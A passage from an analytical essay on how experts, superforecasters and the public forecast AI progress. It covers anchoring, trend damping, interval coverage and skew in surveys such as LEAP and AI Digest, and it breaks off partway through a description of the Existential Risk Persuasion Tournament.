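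That label is too broad because it also covers researchers who argue that growth will slow, and they disagree about the future rather than misjudge the growth they expect. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants knew the growth would continue and still got the number wrong. Forecasters can also avoid this intuitive error by using a calculator, and LEAP's experts typically spend long enough on a survey to work out a few doublings.

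### What LEAP's experts expected of METR's time horizon

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon show how hard it is to recognise damping in practice. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the experts' median forecast was that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months.

METR (2026) estimated a faster pace three months before the survey. On its newer set of tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. That figure is for the horizon at 50% success, but METR reports on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. At this pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to about 6 hours by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast has only about 60% of the doublings implied by the trend, so it looks clearly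 damped.

But experts could have had another trend in mind. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites the well-known doubling time of seven months.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 if the trend continues | Experts' *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 131 days (newer tasks) | 5.8 hours | 0.6 |
| 165 days (older tasks) | 4.4 hours | 0.8 |
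| 7 months | 3.4 hours | 1.0 |

An expert who remembered the seven-month figure and applied it correctly would have given the panel's median answer without damping the trend. The mistake, if it was one, would have been using an old estimate of the trend. METR's change of tasks also made the trend steeper by revising past estimates. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

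The survey gave 1.5 hours as the "current" value, a figure that a machine-written news article, Smith's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Leads METR Time Horizon, Handles 90-Minute Software Tasks*, attributes to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. METR added the model to its page on 15 April, but Google had released it on 19 February, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The value was therefore already two months old if we count from the model's release, as METR does when it plots its trend.

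Counting from February adds 60 days and raises the trend forecast from about 6 hours to about 8. But METR needs time to test new models, so a model released in late December may not have a result by the deadline. METR took 55 days to publish Gemini's result. If it takes as long at the end of the year, the two delays nearly cancel and the trend forecast returns to about 6 hours.

Measurement error matters more. Smith's article gives a 95% confidence interval for Gemini's horizon of 52 minutes to 2 hours 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the lower figure grows to 3.3 hours by the end of the year and the higher one to about 10 hours. The experts' median is inside this range, even though the calculation treats the trend as certain.

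METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes below the experts' median. METR had added no later model by mid-August, but it doesn't test every model. Its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a time horizon.

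An expert who still expected one doubling every seven months, but started from the new result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, would have forecast 6.6 hours instead of 3.4. With METR's faster pace, the forecast would have been about 11 hours. The choice of starting value can therefore matter as much as the expected trend.

### Testing for straight-line thinking

The panel's dates for an 8-hour horizon provide a rough test for exponential growth bias. If the superforecasters assumed linear growth, their median forecast of 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 would imply an increase of about 2.9 hours a year, and the horizon would reach 8 hours in mid-2028. If the horizon instead kept doubling at the pace implied by that forecast, it would reach 8 hours in 2027. The superforecasters' median date for 8 hours was 2028.

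This fits straight-line thinking, but it also fits a belief that progress will slow after 2026. The other groups gave later dates than a straight line implies. The same calculation gives the autumn of 2028 for the experts, who said 2030, and the spring of 2029 for the public, who said 2037. One possible reason is that they expected progress to slow. Another is that they treated the question about dates as separate and gave a date that felt about right.

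Experts sometimes extend a trend without damping it. Another LEAP question was about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027. The background information put the share at 0.27% at the end of 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he checked how the organisers had calculated this figure, looked at data on the self-driving company Waymo, and decided that the share was doubling every year. Three doublings gave him 2.2% for 2027, and another three gave him 17.3% for 2030.

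The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple each year for three years from 0.27%. Their *k* is about 1.6 relative to the trend Mayland used, so they expected growth to accelerate. Mayland thought they gave too little weight to regulation and the difficulty of expanding from city to city. Whichever view proves right, the experts didn't have a general habit of staying close to the latest figure they were shown.

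### Outdated starting values in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 contains several accidental tests of anchoring, because respondents saw starting values that were outdated or that changed while the survey was open. In the clearest case, the survey gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, made up of $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic.

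The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times the starting value given in the survey. If forecasters had applied the same multiple to the true starting value, they would have predicted about $21.8 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was $14.4 billion too low. The old starting value accounts for $5.8 billion of the shortfall, or about 40%.

Epoch AI's estimate of the effect is smaller. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which would have closed only 22% of the gap. The estimates differ because Epoch AI's uses the growth rates people wrote down, while the larger one uses the growth rate implied by their median forecast. Only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts, so the median is probably a better guide to the whole group.

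Either way, most of the error came from the growth rate. The forecasters expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, and it grew by about 4.8. The recent trend may have been slower than 3.4, so the forecasters weren't necessarily damping it. If the whole $4.7 billion was an August figure, revenue had grown by 36% in four months, a rate of about 2.5 times a year. In that case, the forecasters expected growth to speed up, but by less than it did.

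o3 was announced halfway through the survey, and the median FrontierMath forecast was roughly 28% before the announcement and 45% after it. The earlier group's forecast was too low, but the group is very unlikely to have anchored closely on the latest score, since its forecast was about fourteen times the starting score of 2%.

When the starting score rose by 22 points, the median forecast rose by about 16, and the expected gain dropped from about 26 points to about 21. If people had simply added a fixed amount of progress to the latest score, their forecasts would have risen by the full 22. Some reduction in the expected gain makes sense because part of the progress people had expected for 2025 had already happened.

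Epoch AI describes the later forecasts as a slight overreaction to o3. Its analyst made a larger error of the same kind. In May 2025, he wrote that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he gave too much weight to one sudden jump.

A simpler explanation for the survey group is that the starting score came from OpenAI and the final one from Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose 22 points during 2025, from about 18.7% to 40.7%. The later group expected a rise of about 21 points, which was nearly right, but added it to OpenAI's higher starting score.

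The Cybench value was also outdated. The table shows the three forecasts with the starting values corrected and the expected progress unchanged. For FrontierMath, it uses the later group's forecast. It multiplies the corrected revenue by the expected growth factor and adds the expected gain to each of the two corrected benchmark scores.

| Question | Starting value shown | Better starting value | Median forecast | Forecast from the better value | Outcome |
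|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $21.8 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | about 24% | 18.7% | about 45% | about 40% | 40.7% |

All three forecasts move closer to the outcome, including the one that moves down. This suggests that better starting values would have helped, but the calculation assumes that respondents made their forecasts by adding to or multiplying the starting value they were shown. Some surely estimated the final score directly instead. A person who thought "AI will probably solve about 60% of Cybench by then" would have given the same forecast whatever the starting value was.

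In the written explanations for SWE-bench Verified forecasts, Epoch AI found that some people who gave low forecasts had reasoned from an outdated score of 55%, which was displayed until the organisers updated it for o3. This should have lowered the group's median, but the median was still 7 points too high, so correcting those forecasts would have increased the group's error.

None of these cases is a randomized experiment, so the people who answered before and after o3 may have differed in other ways. The o3 result was also evidence of both the current level of AI capability and the speed of progress. A group that changed its forecast after the announcement may have been responding to that evidence, as forecasters should.

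Epoch AI read a few dozen of the explanations respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that they often said the benchmark was hard without addressing the existing trend. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. A forecast that is too low for this reason comes from misjudging what companies would report, rather than from the starting value or a poor grasp of growth.

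### When expecting less than the trend is sensible

The most obvious reason to expect smaller gains than the recent trend suggests is that a benchmark has a maximum score. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% implied a further gain of about 16 points after o3, but the actual gain was about 9. Forecasters would have done better if they had expected the trend to slow more, because little room for improvement remained.

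Sudden early gains are another reason every forecaster has to assume the recent trend will slow and decide by how much. Scores on FrontierMath rose by 22 points within a month of its release. At that rate, they would have passed 100% by the following spring.

Noise also justifies some caution, though in a less obvious way. A single year's gain depends partly on luck, such as which company released a model just before the deadline. The best forecast therefore lies somewhere between the latest gain and the typical gain on similar benchmarks:

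expected gain = typical gain + *r* × (latest gain − typical gain)

Here *r* is the share of the variation in gains that comes from lasting differences between benchmarks; the rest is luck. Suppose the typical gain is 20 points a year and *r* is one half. If a benchmark has just gained 40 points, the forecaster should expect a gain of 30 next, which is a *k* of 0.75. If it gained only 5, the forecaster should expect 12.5, a *k* of 2.5. Because of noise, forecasters should therefore expect less than a steep trend implies and more than a shallow one implies, as Harvey and Reimers' participants did. Noise does not justify cutting every trend, which is what a forecaster does by always staying near the latest score.

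Forecasters can be misled by a single step in METR's data. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. tdko, a poster on an internet forum, called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which the horizon would reach 4 hours by the end of 2025. That deadline was far too early, since the best value was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. A single update to METR's page then raised it to 3.1 hours. Judging the trend by GPT-5's small gain would have led a forecaster to expect far too little progress, though the later jump might lead one to expect far too much.

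Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, so the argument for damping their trend has to rest on something else, such as limits on money, computer chips or training data. METR reports that exponential growth fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It doesn't fit an S-curve, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, and tiny changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of where growth will stop, but it isn't evidence that growth will continue indefinitely.

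A forecast can also be too low without any damping, if progress speeds up. The error splits into two parts:

outcome − forecast = (1 − *k*) × trend change + (actual change − trend change)

The first term is the part of the trend that the forecaster left out, and the second is how far reality departed from the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the second. It puts AI models that took different benchmarks on one scale of ability and extends the line through the leading models. The same extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. Anchoring and intuitions about growth don't affect a formula, so we should expect human forecasts from that period to fall somewhat short even when the forecasters made no psychological error.

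Comparing expert forecasts with a formula only works if the analyst picks the trend in advance. Several doubling times have been published, so an analyst who chose afterward could use the fastest trend to find damping or the slowest to defend the experts.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

No published experiment appears to have tested for anchoring or interval skew in experts' forecasts of AI capabilities by randomly varying what the experts saw, so the direct evidence is observational. Sarma and colleagues list anchoring among the possible weaknesses of expert surveys on AI, but the list doesn't show how much anchoring affects the forecasts.

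The closest results come from the public and concern a different question, the risk of human extinction. In work connected with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the public's median estimate was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. The two versions differed in their example probabilities and in whether people answered in percentages or odds, so the result can't isolate the effect of the examples. It suggests that presentation can change estimates enormously when people have little idea of the answer.

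The organisers of an existing survey could easily add a test for anchoring in experts. They could give everyone the same full history of a benchmark's scores, but randomly vary which true figure appears in the question. Half the panel might see the best score from six months ago, clearly dated, and half might see the latest one. On FrontierMath, half could have seen OpenAI's figure for o3 and half Epoch AI's. Because both groups would have the same information, a rational forecaster would give the same answer in either group, so any consistent difference between them would be anchoring.

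The organisers could run this test without waiting for outcomes, which helps because a year of AI progress yields only a handful of them. It would show whether the displayed number changes people's forecasts, but not whether it makes them more accurate. If the organisers also collected intervals, they could check whether a low starting score lowers the bottom of the interval more than the top, as Holm and colleagues' results on skewness make plausible.

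The organisers would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting anchoring on one benchmark. This assumes that experts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, that the two displayed scores are 10 points apart, and that the anchoring index is 0.36, as with the wheel of fortune. The groups' average forecasts would then differ by 3.6 points. LEAP had 339 experts in its first three rounds, so it would have to combine results from several benchmarks.

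To test separately for damping, the organisers could show people real but unlabelled series that end at the same score after a steep or shallow rise, and see how much of each trend they continue. They could then reveal that the series are AI benchmarks and ask again. If people damped the trends equally before and after, the cause would be a general habit, but if they did so only after learning what the series were, it would more likely be their beliefs about AI.

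To test for exponential growth bias, the organisers could ask for forecasts one, two and three years ahead and randomly assign people to see the past data on either an ordinary chart or one where each doubling takes up the same height. Steady doubling forms a straight line on the second chart, so people can extend it correctly by eye. Someone who truly expects a slowdown should give the same forecast with either chart.

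Researchers would have to settle the details in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows that such choices can lead to different conclusions, using an anchoring experiment on language models instead of people. The experiment was run in 2,430 versions, which varied the model, the instructions, the distance of the anchor, its presentation, the question and the treatment of outliers. A survey team with the same freedom could find anchoring or not, depending on which version it reported.

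LEAP is also well placed to study whether forecasters anchor on their own previous answers. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale whose maximum, 10, means a change comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. They may have been reluctant to change their minds, or seen little in those nine months that was relevant to 2040. Reminding a random half of the panel of their earlier answers would help distinguish these explanations.

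## How wide and how lopsided the intervals are

A median forecast that stays too close to the latest score does less harm if the interval around it is wide enough. Someone whose median forecast for the best Cybench score was 62% was 20 points below the actual result of 82%, but if their 80% interval reached up to 85%, it still included that result. Experiments on other subjects suggest that most people would make their intervals too narrow. The evidence on AI forecasts is more mixed, and most of it concerns how wide the intervals are rather than how lopsided.

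### Overprecision in laboratory experiments

Psychologists usually study intervals with general-knowledge questions, because they can check the answers immediately. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges on quantities such as US egg production. The students aimed for ranges that would miss the true value about 2% of the time, but more than 40% of the true values fell outside them. Their 50% intervals contained only about a third of the true values.

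If people's errors follow a bell curve, the students' 50% intervals were about 64% as wide as they should have been, and their 98% intervals were only about a third as wide. So the students misjudged the extremes much more than the middle. If AI experts do the same, LEAP may be right to ask for quartiles, because a curve fitted through an expert's quartiles could estimate the extremes better than the expert's own guesses.

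Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, given how accurate their information was. On a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the true value 39% of the time. At that ratio, someone whose information justified a 35-point range for a Cybench score would give a 14-point range.

These experiments don't measure how overprecise people are about AI. Quiz facts are often surprising, which makes ranges look too narrow, and participants may know nothing about topics like egg production. AI forecasters usually know the latest score and the maximum, so they have a rough idea of how wide a sensible range could be.

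### Intervals that could not all be right

One survey about AI revealed overprecision before anyone knew the outcomes. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), an AI security researcher, asked readers of his website to answer 30 forecasting questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the valuations of AI companies. He had noticed that many people held very confident opinions about AI's future, and he thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier.

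Carlini asked readers for 90% intervals. One question was what percentage of other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) pointed out that at most half of the readers could be right on this question, whatever happened, because they chose narrow ranges that often didn't overlap, even though anyone could have answered "0 to 100%".

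Counting how many intervals contain each possible outcome gives such a limit, because the largest count is the most intervals that can be right. If half the readers had said 50% to 75% and the other half 80% to 95%, no outcome could have fallen in both ranges. At least half of these 90% intervals would have missed, when only a tenth should.

Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all his questions, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. One question wouldn't prove much, because a group of well-calibrated people can sometimes split into two camps, one of which is badly misinformed. But if that happened on question after question, their average coverage would be far below 90%, and they wouldn't be well calibrated. The wording may have contributed, since the contest question asked readers to complete the awkward phrase "better than between X% and Y% of all other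 participants".

The share of forecasters whose intervals contain the real outcome could also be lower than the limit of one half, because the outcome may not be the value that the most intervals contain. By February 2025, Carlini thought OpenAI's o3 would probably already score above 90% on this question. It was too early for him to grade the forecasts, and no later grading appears to have been published.

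According to *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the researchers in Grace's 2016 survey gave 90% confidence intervals for AI milestones and were wrong only once, about the game Angry Birds. That single failure doesn't show that their ranges were wide enough, because a 90% date can't fail until it has passed. Very few had passed by 2023, since the median researcher had put even the 50% date within five and a half years for only eight of the 32 scored milestones.

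### Coverage in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is a better test because all seven questions in the table have outcomes. Epoch AI counted how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share of respondents who gave one | Coverage | Outcome compared with the group's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 39% | 86.6% | 0.03 higher |
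| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 39% | 87.0% | 7.1 points lower |
| Cybench | 130 | 38% | 70.0% | 20 points higher |
| OSWorld | 127 | 36% | 85.8% | 12.6 points higher |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 37% | 76.5% | 0.7 points higher |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 35% | 57.7% | 1.9 times as high |
| Public concern | 111 | 35% | 73.0% | About a third as high |

Overall, 81% of the benchmark intervals contained the outcome, as did 77% of the intervals on all seven questions. These figures are close to the intended 80% and about twice the coverage that Soll and Klayman's narrowest intervals imply. They suggest that AI forecasters aren't always as overprecise as people answering quiz questions.

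They don't show that the respondents were well calibrated, though, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome. Suppose the respondents' medians follow a bell curve around the group's median with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everyone's interval extends 15 points either side of their own median. Coverage depends heavily on where the outcome falls.

| Distance of the outcome from the group's median | Coverage |
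|---|---|
| 0 points | 87% |
| 10 points | 69% |
| 20 points | 31% |

The intervals are the same in every row. Over many questions, their coverage would average 80% if the errors in the group's median had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the errors were larger, the intervals would be too narrow. The RE-Bench coverage of 86.6% matches the top row of this example, and the RE-Bench outcome was almost exactly at the group's median. That coverage may therefore reflect an accurate group median more than well-judged widths.

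The median forecast for FrontierMath was also accurate, but coverage was lower. Binksmith and colleagues report that respondents who answered before o3 had a median below 24%, while those who answered afterwards had a median above the outcome of 40.7%. Probably few individual forecasts were centred on the outcome.

The intervals were also optional, and more than 60% of respondents on each question didn't give a valid one. People who understand intervals, or who have thought harder about their uncertainty, may be more likely to give one. For Cybench, 91 of the 130 intervals (70%) contained the outcome. If the other 215 respondents had given intervals and 40% of those had contained the outcome, the share across all respondents would have been 51%.

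The OSWorld coverage of 85.8% probably refers to the original outcome of 66.3%, which was corrected to 72.6%. The correction would turn intervals that end between those two numbers into misses and intervals that start there into hits. The group's median was 60%, so more intervals probably end in that range than start in it, and coverage against the corrected outcome is likely to be somewhat lower. Epoch AI noted that respondents seemed quite uncertain about OSWorld, which may be why coverage was high despite a sizeable error in the median.

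Revenue had by far the lowest coverage. Benchmark scores have obvious limits at 0% and 100%, but revenue has no upper limit. This fits the idea that known limits help people choose a sensible interval width, though one revenue question in an exceptional year can't confirm it.

### When experts disagree more than their ranges allow

It's possible to check LEAP's intervals before the outcomes are known, using the same idea as with Carlini's survey. If experts disagree widely, most of them must be some distance from the outcome wherever it lands, and their ranges should reflect this. For any group of forecasts,

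average squared error of the members = (outcome − group average)² + variance of the members' forecasts

The first term on the right can't be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. If their ranges are right on average, the variance within each person's distribution must be at least as large as the disagreement between people, and larger if the group's average is ever wrong.

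Across all the questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variance to the experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among them. On these figures, the experts' ranges would be slightly too narrow even if the group's average forecast were always perfect.

A more concrete example is the share of US working hours that people will do with the help of generative AI in 2030. The combined distribution has a standard deviation of 22 points, and 53% of its variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty, so the variance is about 257 from individual uncertainty and 227 from disagreement. The difference before rounding is 29, the square of 5.4, so the experts' ranges are wide enough only if the group's average typically lands within about 5 points of the outcome. That would be impressive accuracy for a five-year forecast of a share that was only about 4%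 when generative AI was two years into widespread use.

If the group's average instead missed by 15 points, about as much as the experts differ from each other, their ranges would need to be about a third wider.

This is evidence of overprecision, but it isn't conclusive. A few experts with extreme forecasts can greatly increase the variance while the typical expert's range remains reasonable. The calculation also relies on the curves that Murphy and colleagues fitted to each person's three quartiles. If experts think extreme outcomes are more likely than the curves imply, they are more uncertain than the calculation assumes.

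### Measuring skew

Two intervals can be equally wide and leave very different amounts of room above the median. A simple measure of this skew is

skew = (*U* + *L* − 2*M*) / (*U* − *L*)

where *L* and *U* are the lower and upper ends of the interval and *M* is the central estimate. The numerator is the distance from the median up to the top, minus the distance down to the bottom. Skew is 0 if the distances are equal, positive if there is more room above and negative if there is more room below. It reaches 1 or −1 when the median is at one end of the interval. Statisticians call it Bowley skewness when the ends are the 25th and 75th percentiles.

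The invented Cybench forecast from earlier has a median of 62.5%. Its 80% interval runs from 50% to 85%, which gives a skew of 10/35, or +0.29. Its 50% interval runs from 55% to 72.5%, which gives a skew of only +0.14. An analyst who compared LEAP's 50% intervals with AI Digest's 80% intervals could therefore find a difference in skew even if both groups of forecasters believed the same thing.

Some skew can be appropriate, because the limits of 0% and 100% tend to make intervals lopsided. Working in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, is one way to allow for these limits. A median forecast of 62% corresponds to odds of 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.63, and log-odds of 0.49. Subtracting and adding 1 gives log-odds of −0.51 and 1.49, which correspond to 37.5% and 81.6%. The steps are equal in log-odds, but the interval extends 24.5 percentage points below the median and 19.6 above it,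 which is a skew of −0.11.

The same calculation for other medians shows how the skew depends on the distance to the limits.

| Median | Interval one step either side in log-odds | Skew in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% to 23.2% | +0.37 |
| 30% | 13.6% to 53.8% | +0.18 |
| 50% | 26.9% to 73.1% | 0 |
| 62% | 37.5% to 81.6% | −0.11 |
| 88% | 73.0% to 95.2% | −0.35 |

For steps of size *d*, the skew is (1 − 2*M*) × (*e*^*d* − 1)/(*e*^*d* + 1), with *M* written as a fraction. The skew is positive when *M* is below 50% and negative when it is above, and its magnitude grows with the width of the interval. A forecaster who gives downward-skewed intervals for nearly solved benchmarks and upward-skewed ones for new benchmarks may simply be accounting for the limits at 0% and 100%.

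On Cybench, the floor was the existing best score, which respondents believed was 35%. A median of 62% was therefore 27 points into a 65-point range, slightly below the middle. Moving 1 unit of log-odds in each direction from the median within that range gives an interval from 48.5% to 77.8%, with a skew of +0.08. The same calculation with a floor of 0% gives a negative skew, so an analyst who used that floor might wrongly conclude that a sensible forecaster was leaning too far upwards.

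### How people skew intervals around a trend

Experiments on trending series suggest that people also skew intervals for reasons unrelated to any limit. Werner De Bondt (1993), in *Betting on trends*, asked people without financial expertise to forecast share prices and exchange rates. Their central forecasts continued past trends, but their intervals were skewed in the opposite direction. After prices had risen, they left more room below their central forecast than above it, and after a fall they did the reverse.

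De Bondt called this hedging. *The asymmetry of judgemental confidence intervals in time series forecasting* (Marcus O'Connor, William Remus and Ken Griggs, 2001) also found lopsided intervals, which suggests that people don't naturally draw symmetric intervals around a trending series.

Hedging can be reasonable for share prices, because they often reverse and someone who has bet too heavily on a trend benefits from leaving room for a fall. AI benchmark forecasts are different because people who damp the trend have already put their median too low, so leaning the interval downwards lowers its upper end further. A best score also can't fall, so at worst progress stops.

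Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose 20 points last year to 30%. A forecaster expects slower progress, predicts 45% for next year and gives an 80% interval 25 points wide. The table shows the interval scores, where lower is better, for three ways of placing that interval.

| 80% interval | Skew | Progress almost stops (32%) | Trend continues (50%) | Progress accelerates (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
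| 30% to 55% | −0.2 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| 32.5% to 57.5% | 0 | 30 | 25 | 100 |
| 35% to 60% | +0.2 | 55 | 25 | 75 |

Hedging against the trend scores 50 points worse than leaning upwards for any outcome of 60% or higher. It scores 50 points better only if there is no progress at all, and this advantage shrinks to zero by the time the benchmark result reaches 35%. Hedging is therefore a bad choice unless the forecaster thinks near-complete stagnation is about as likely as a large acceleration. It would be a good choice for a benchmark that few companies still use, because new results might never appear.

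### The skew of actual AI forecasts

LEAP's published results allow a rough check for hedging. For several questions, Murphy and colleagues report the medians of the panelists' 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The table shows the skew formula's results for some of these questions, first in percentage points and then in log-odds.

| Group and question | Median 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | Skew in points | Skew in log-odds |
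|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9%, 18%, 28% | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| Experts: US revenue from new drugs that comes from AI-discovered ones, 2040 | 10%, 25%, 43% | +0.09 | −0.15 |
| Experts: self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 8%, 20%, 35% | +0.11 | −0.16 |
| Superforecasters: the same trips | 4%, 8%, 20% | +0.50 | +0.18 |
| Public: the same trips | 5%, 12%, 20% | +0.07 | −0.22 |

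In percentage points, all of these ranges extend further above the median than below it. Murphy and colleagues describe the experts' forecasts of the share of self-driving trips as having a long tail, because the median expert gave a 25% chance that the share would exceed 35%. But the median forecast of 20% is close to 0%, which leaves more room above it than below. The experts' range is less skewed upwards than those limits alone would suggest, and in log-odds, which account for the limits, it extends further below the median than above it.

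All three quantities in the table are small and expected to grow, so hedging against the trend would produce the downward lean in the experts' intervals in log-odds. The superforecasters' intervals leaned upward on self-driving trips. They had the lowest median of the three groups and may have thought slow growth was likely but a sudden expansion still possible.

Other questions don't show hedging. The experts' quartiles for private investment in AI in 2030 were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion, a skew of +0.24. But investment has no ceiling and tends to grow by percentages, so it is more natural to measure the skew in ratios, which gives only +0.04. For the arrival of AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports expert quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. The skew is +0.15, but a longer upper side on a date means more room for *slow* progress. That question was also conditional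 on AGI arriving before 2100, which excludes later dates and may shorten the upper side.

These figures describe the group's medians, which may hide the skew of individual forecasts. Suppose three panelists give these quartiles:

| Panelist | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 20% | +0.60 |
| B | 18% | 20% | 30% | +0.67 |
| C | 5% | 25% | 60% | +0.27 |
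| Median of each column | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0 |

Every panelist's interval is skewed upwards, but the column medians form a symmetric interval. The last row's skew is calculated from those three medians, which come from different panelists.

Combining everyone's distributions has the opposite effect, because disagreement between experts can add skew. For self-driving trips in 2030, the middle half of the experts' combined distribution ran from 6.9% to 46.2%, with a median of 19.2%. Its skew was +0.37, more than three times the skew calculated from the medians. The experts' central estimates were also lopsided, with a quarter at or below 10% and a quarter at or above 40%. A reader who sees only the combined distribution might conclude that each expert left a lot of room for rapid growth.

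Ajeya Cotra's forecasts on Planned Obsolescence for the end of 2026 avoid this problem because they come from one person. Her 60% intervals have skews of +0.58 for AI company revenue, +0.28 for the time horizon and −0.56 for the public's net view of AI. For the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, she gave a central estimate of 2% and an interval from 1% to 7%, a skew of +0.67.

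Cotra's revenue interval leans upwards even when measured in ratios, with a skew of +0.25. In the previous year's AI Digest survey, she predicted about $17 billion for a quantity that reached roughly $30 billion. The upward lean may be a response to that error or reflect her view of a market in which revenue had just grown about fivefold in a year. Either way, she wasn't hedging against the trend. One forecaster's intervals don't show what others do, and the outcomes for these questions aren't due until the end of the year.

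### What the coverage figures reveal about skew

Epoch AI's coverage figures give some indirect evidence of skew. On the revenue question, 57.7% of the intervals contained the outcome of $30.4 billion, so more than half had an upper end at least that high. The group's median forecast was $16 billion. If the people who gave intervals had similar medians to everyone else, a typical interval extended at least $14.4 billion above the median. It probably extended no more than $11.3 billion below it, because few people would have expected revenue to fall below the starting figure of $4.7 billion. On these assumptions, the typical interval leaned upwards in dollars, with a skew of at least +0.12.

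The respondents left more room above their medians than below, but many still didn't leave enough. Their main errors were medians that were too low and perhaps intervals that were too narrow. These figures don't show whether the intervals were also skewed upwards when measured as ratios.

The medians also suggest which side the misses were on. The group's median for Cybench was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so an interval entirely above the outcome would be very unusual. Nearly all of the 30% of intervals that missed must have ended too low. The same reasoning suggests that almost every miss on revenue was too low and almost every miss on public concern was too high. For RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the outcome was close to the group's median, so there were probably misses on both sides. On SWE-bench Verified, some intervals may have started above 80.9%, while others, from people who relied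 on the outdated score of 55%, may have ended below it.

These are inferences, because nobody appears to have published, for either AI Digest or LEAP, how many misses fell above and below the intervals or how skewed individual intervals were. Murphy and colleagues left even the gap between each person's 25th and 75th percentiles to future work. The AI Digest organisers could calculate both the count of misses on each side and the skew from the answers they hold. For the LiveCodeBench Pro question, the Forecasting Research Institute could count the panelists whose 75th percentile for 2026 was below the 33% that GPT-5.2 scored soon after the survey.

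The split between misses above and below the intervals matters because total coverage doesn't show how to improve them. Suppose that, over many questions, a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes. If 15% of outcomes fall above the intervals and 15% below, the forecaster should widen both sides. If 28% fall above and 2% below, widening the lower side would make the interval score worse, because each extra point of width adds one point to the penalty and would rarely prevent a miss. The forecaster should instead raise the upper end a lot and raise the lower end until 10% of outcomes fall below it.

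## What subject expertise and forecasting skill change

Hypermind's contestants, chosen for their forecasting records, and LEAP's experts, chosen for their subject knowledge, have both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. To find out what each qualification adds, researchers have to ask both kinds of people the same questions and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this in two studies, with nearly opposite results.

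### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but their own table shows 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI, so they probably swapped the two totals.

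In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger describes four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing other people's answers.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members could revise again.
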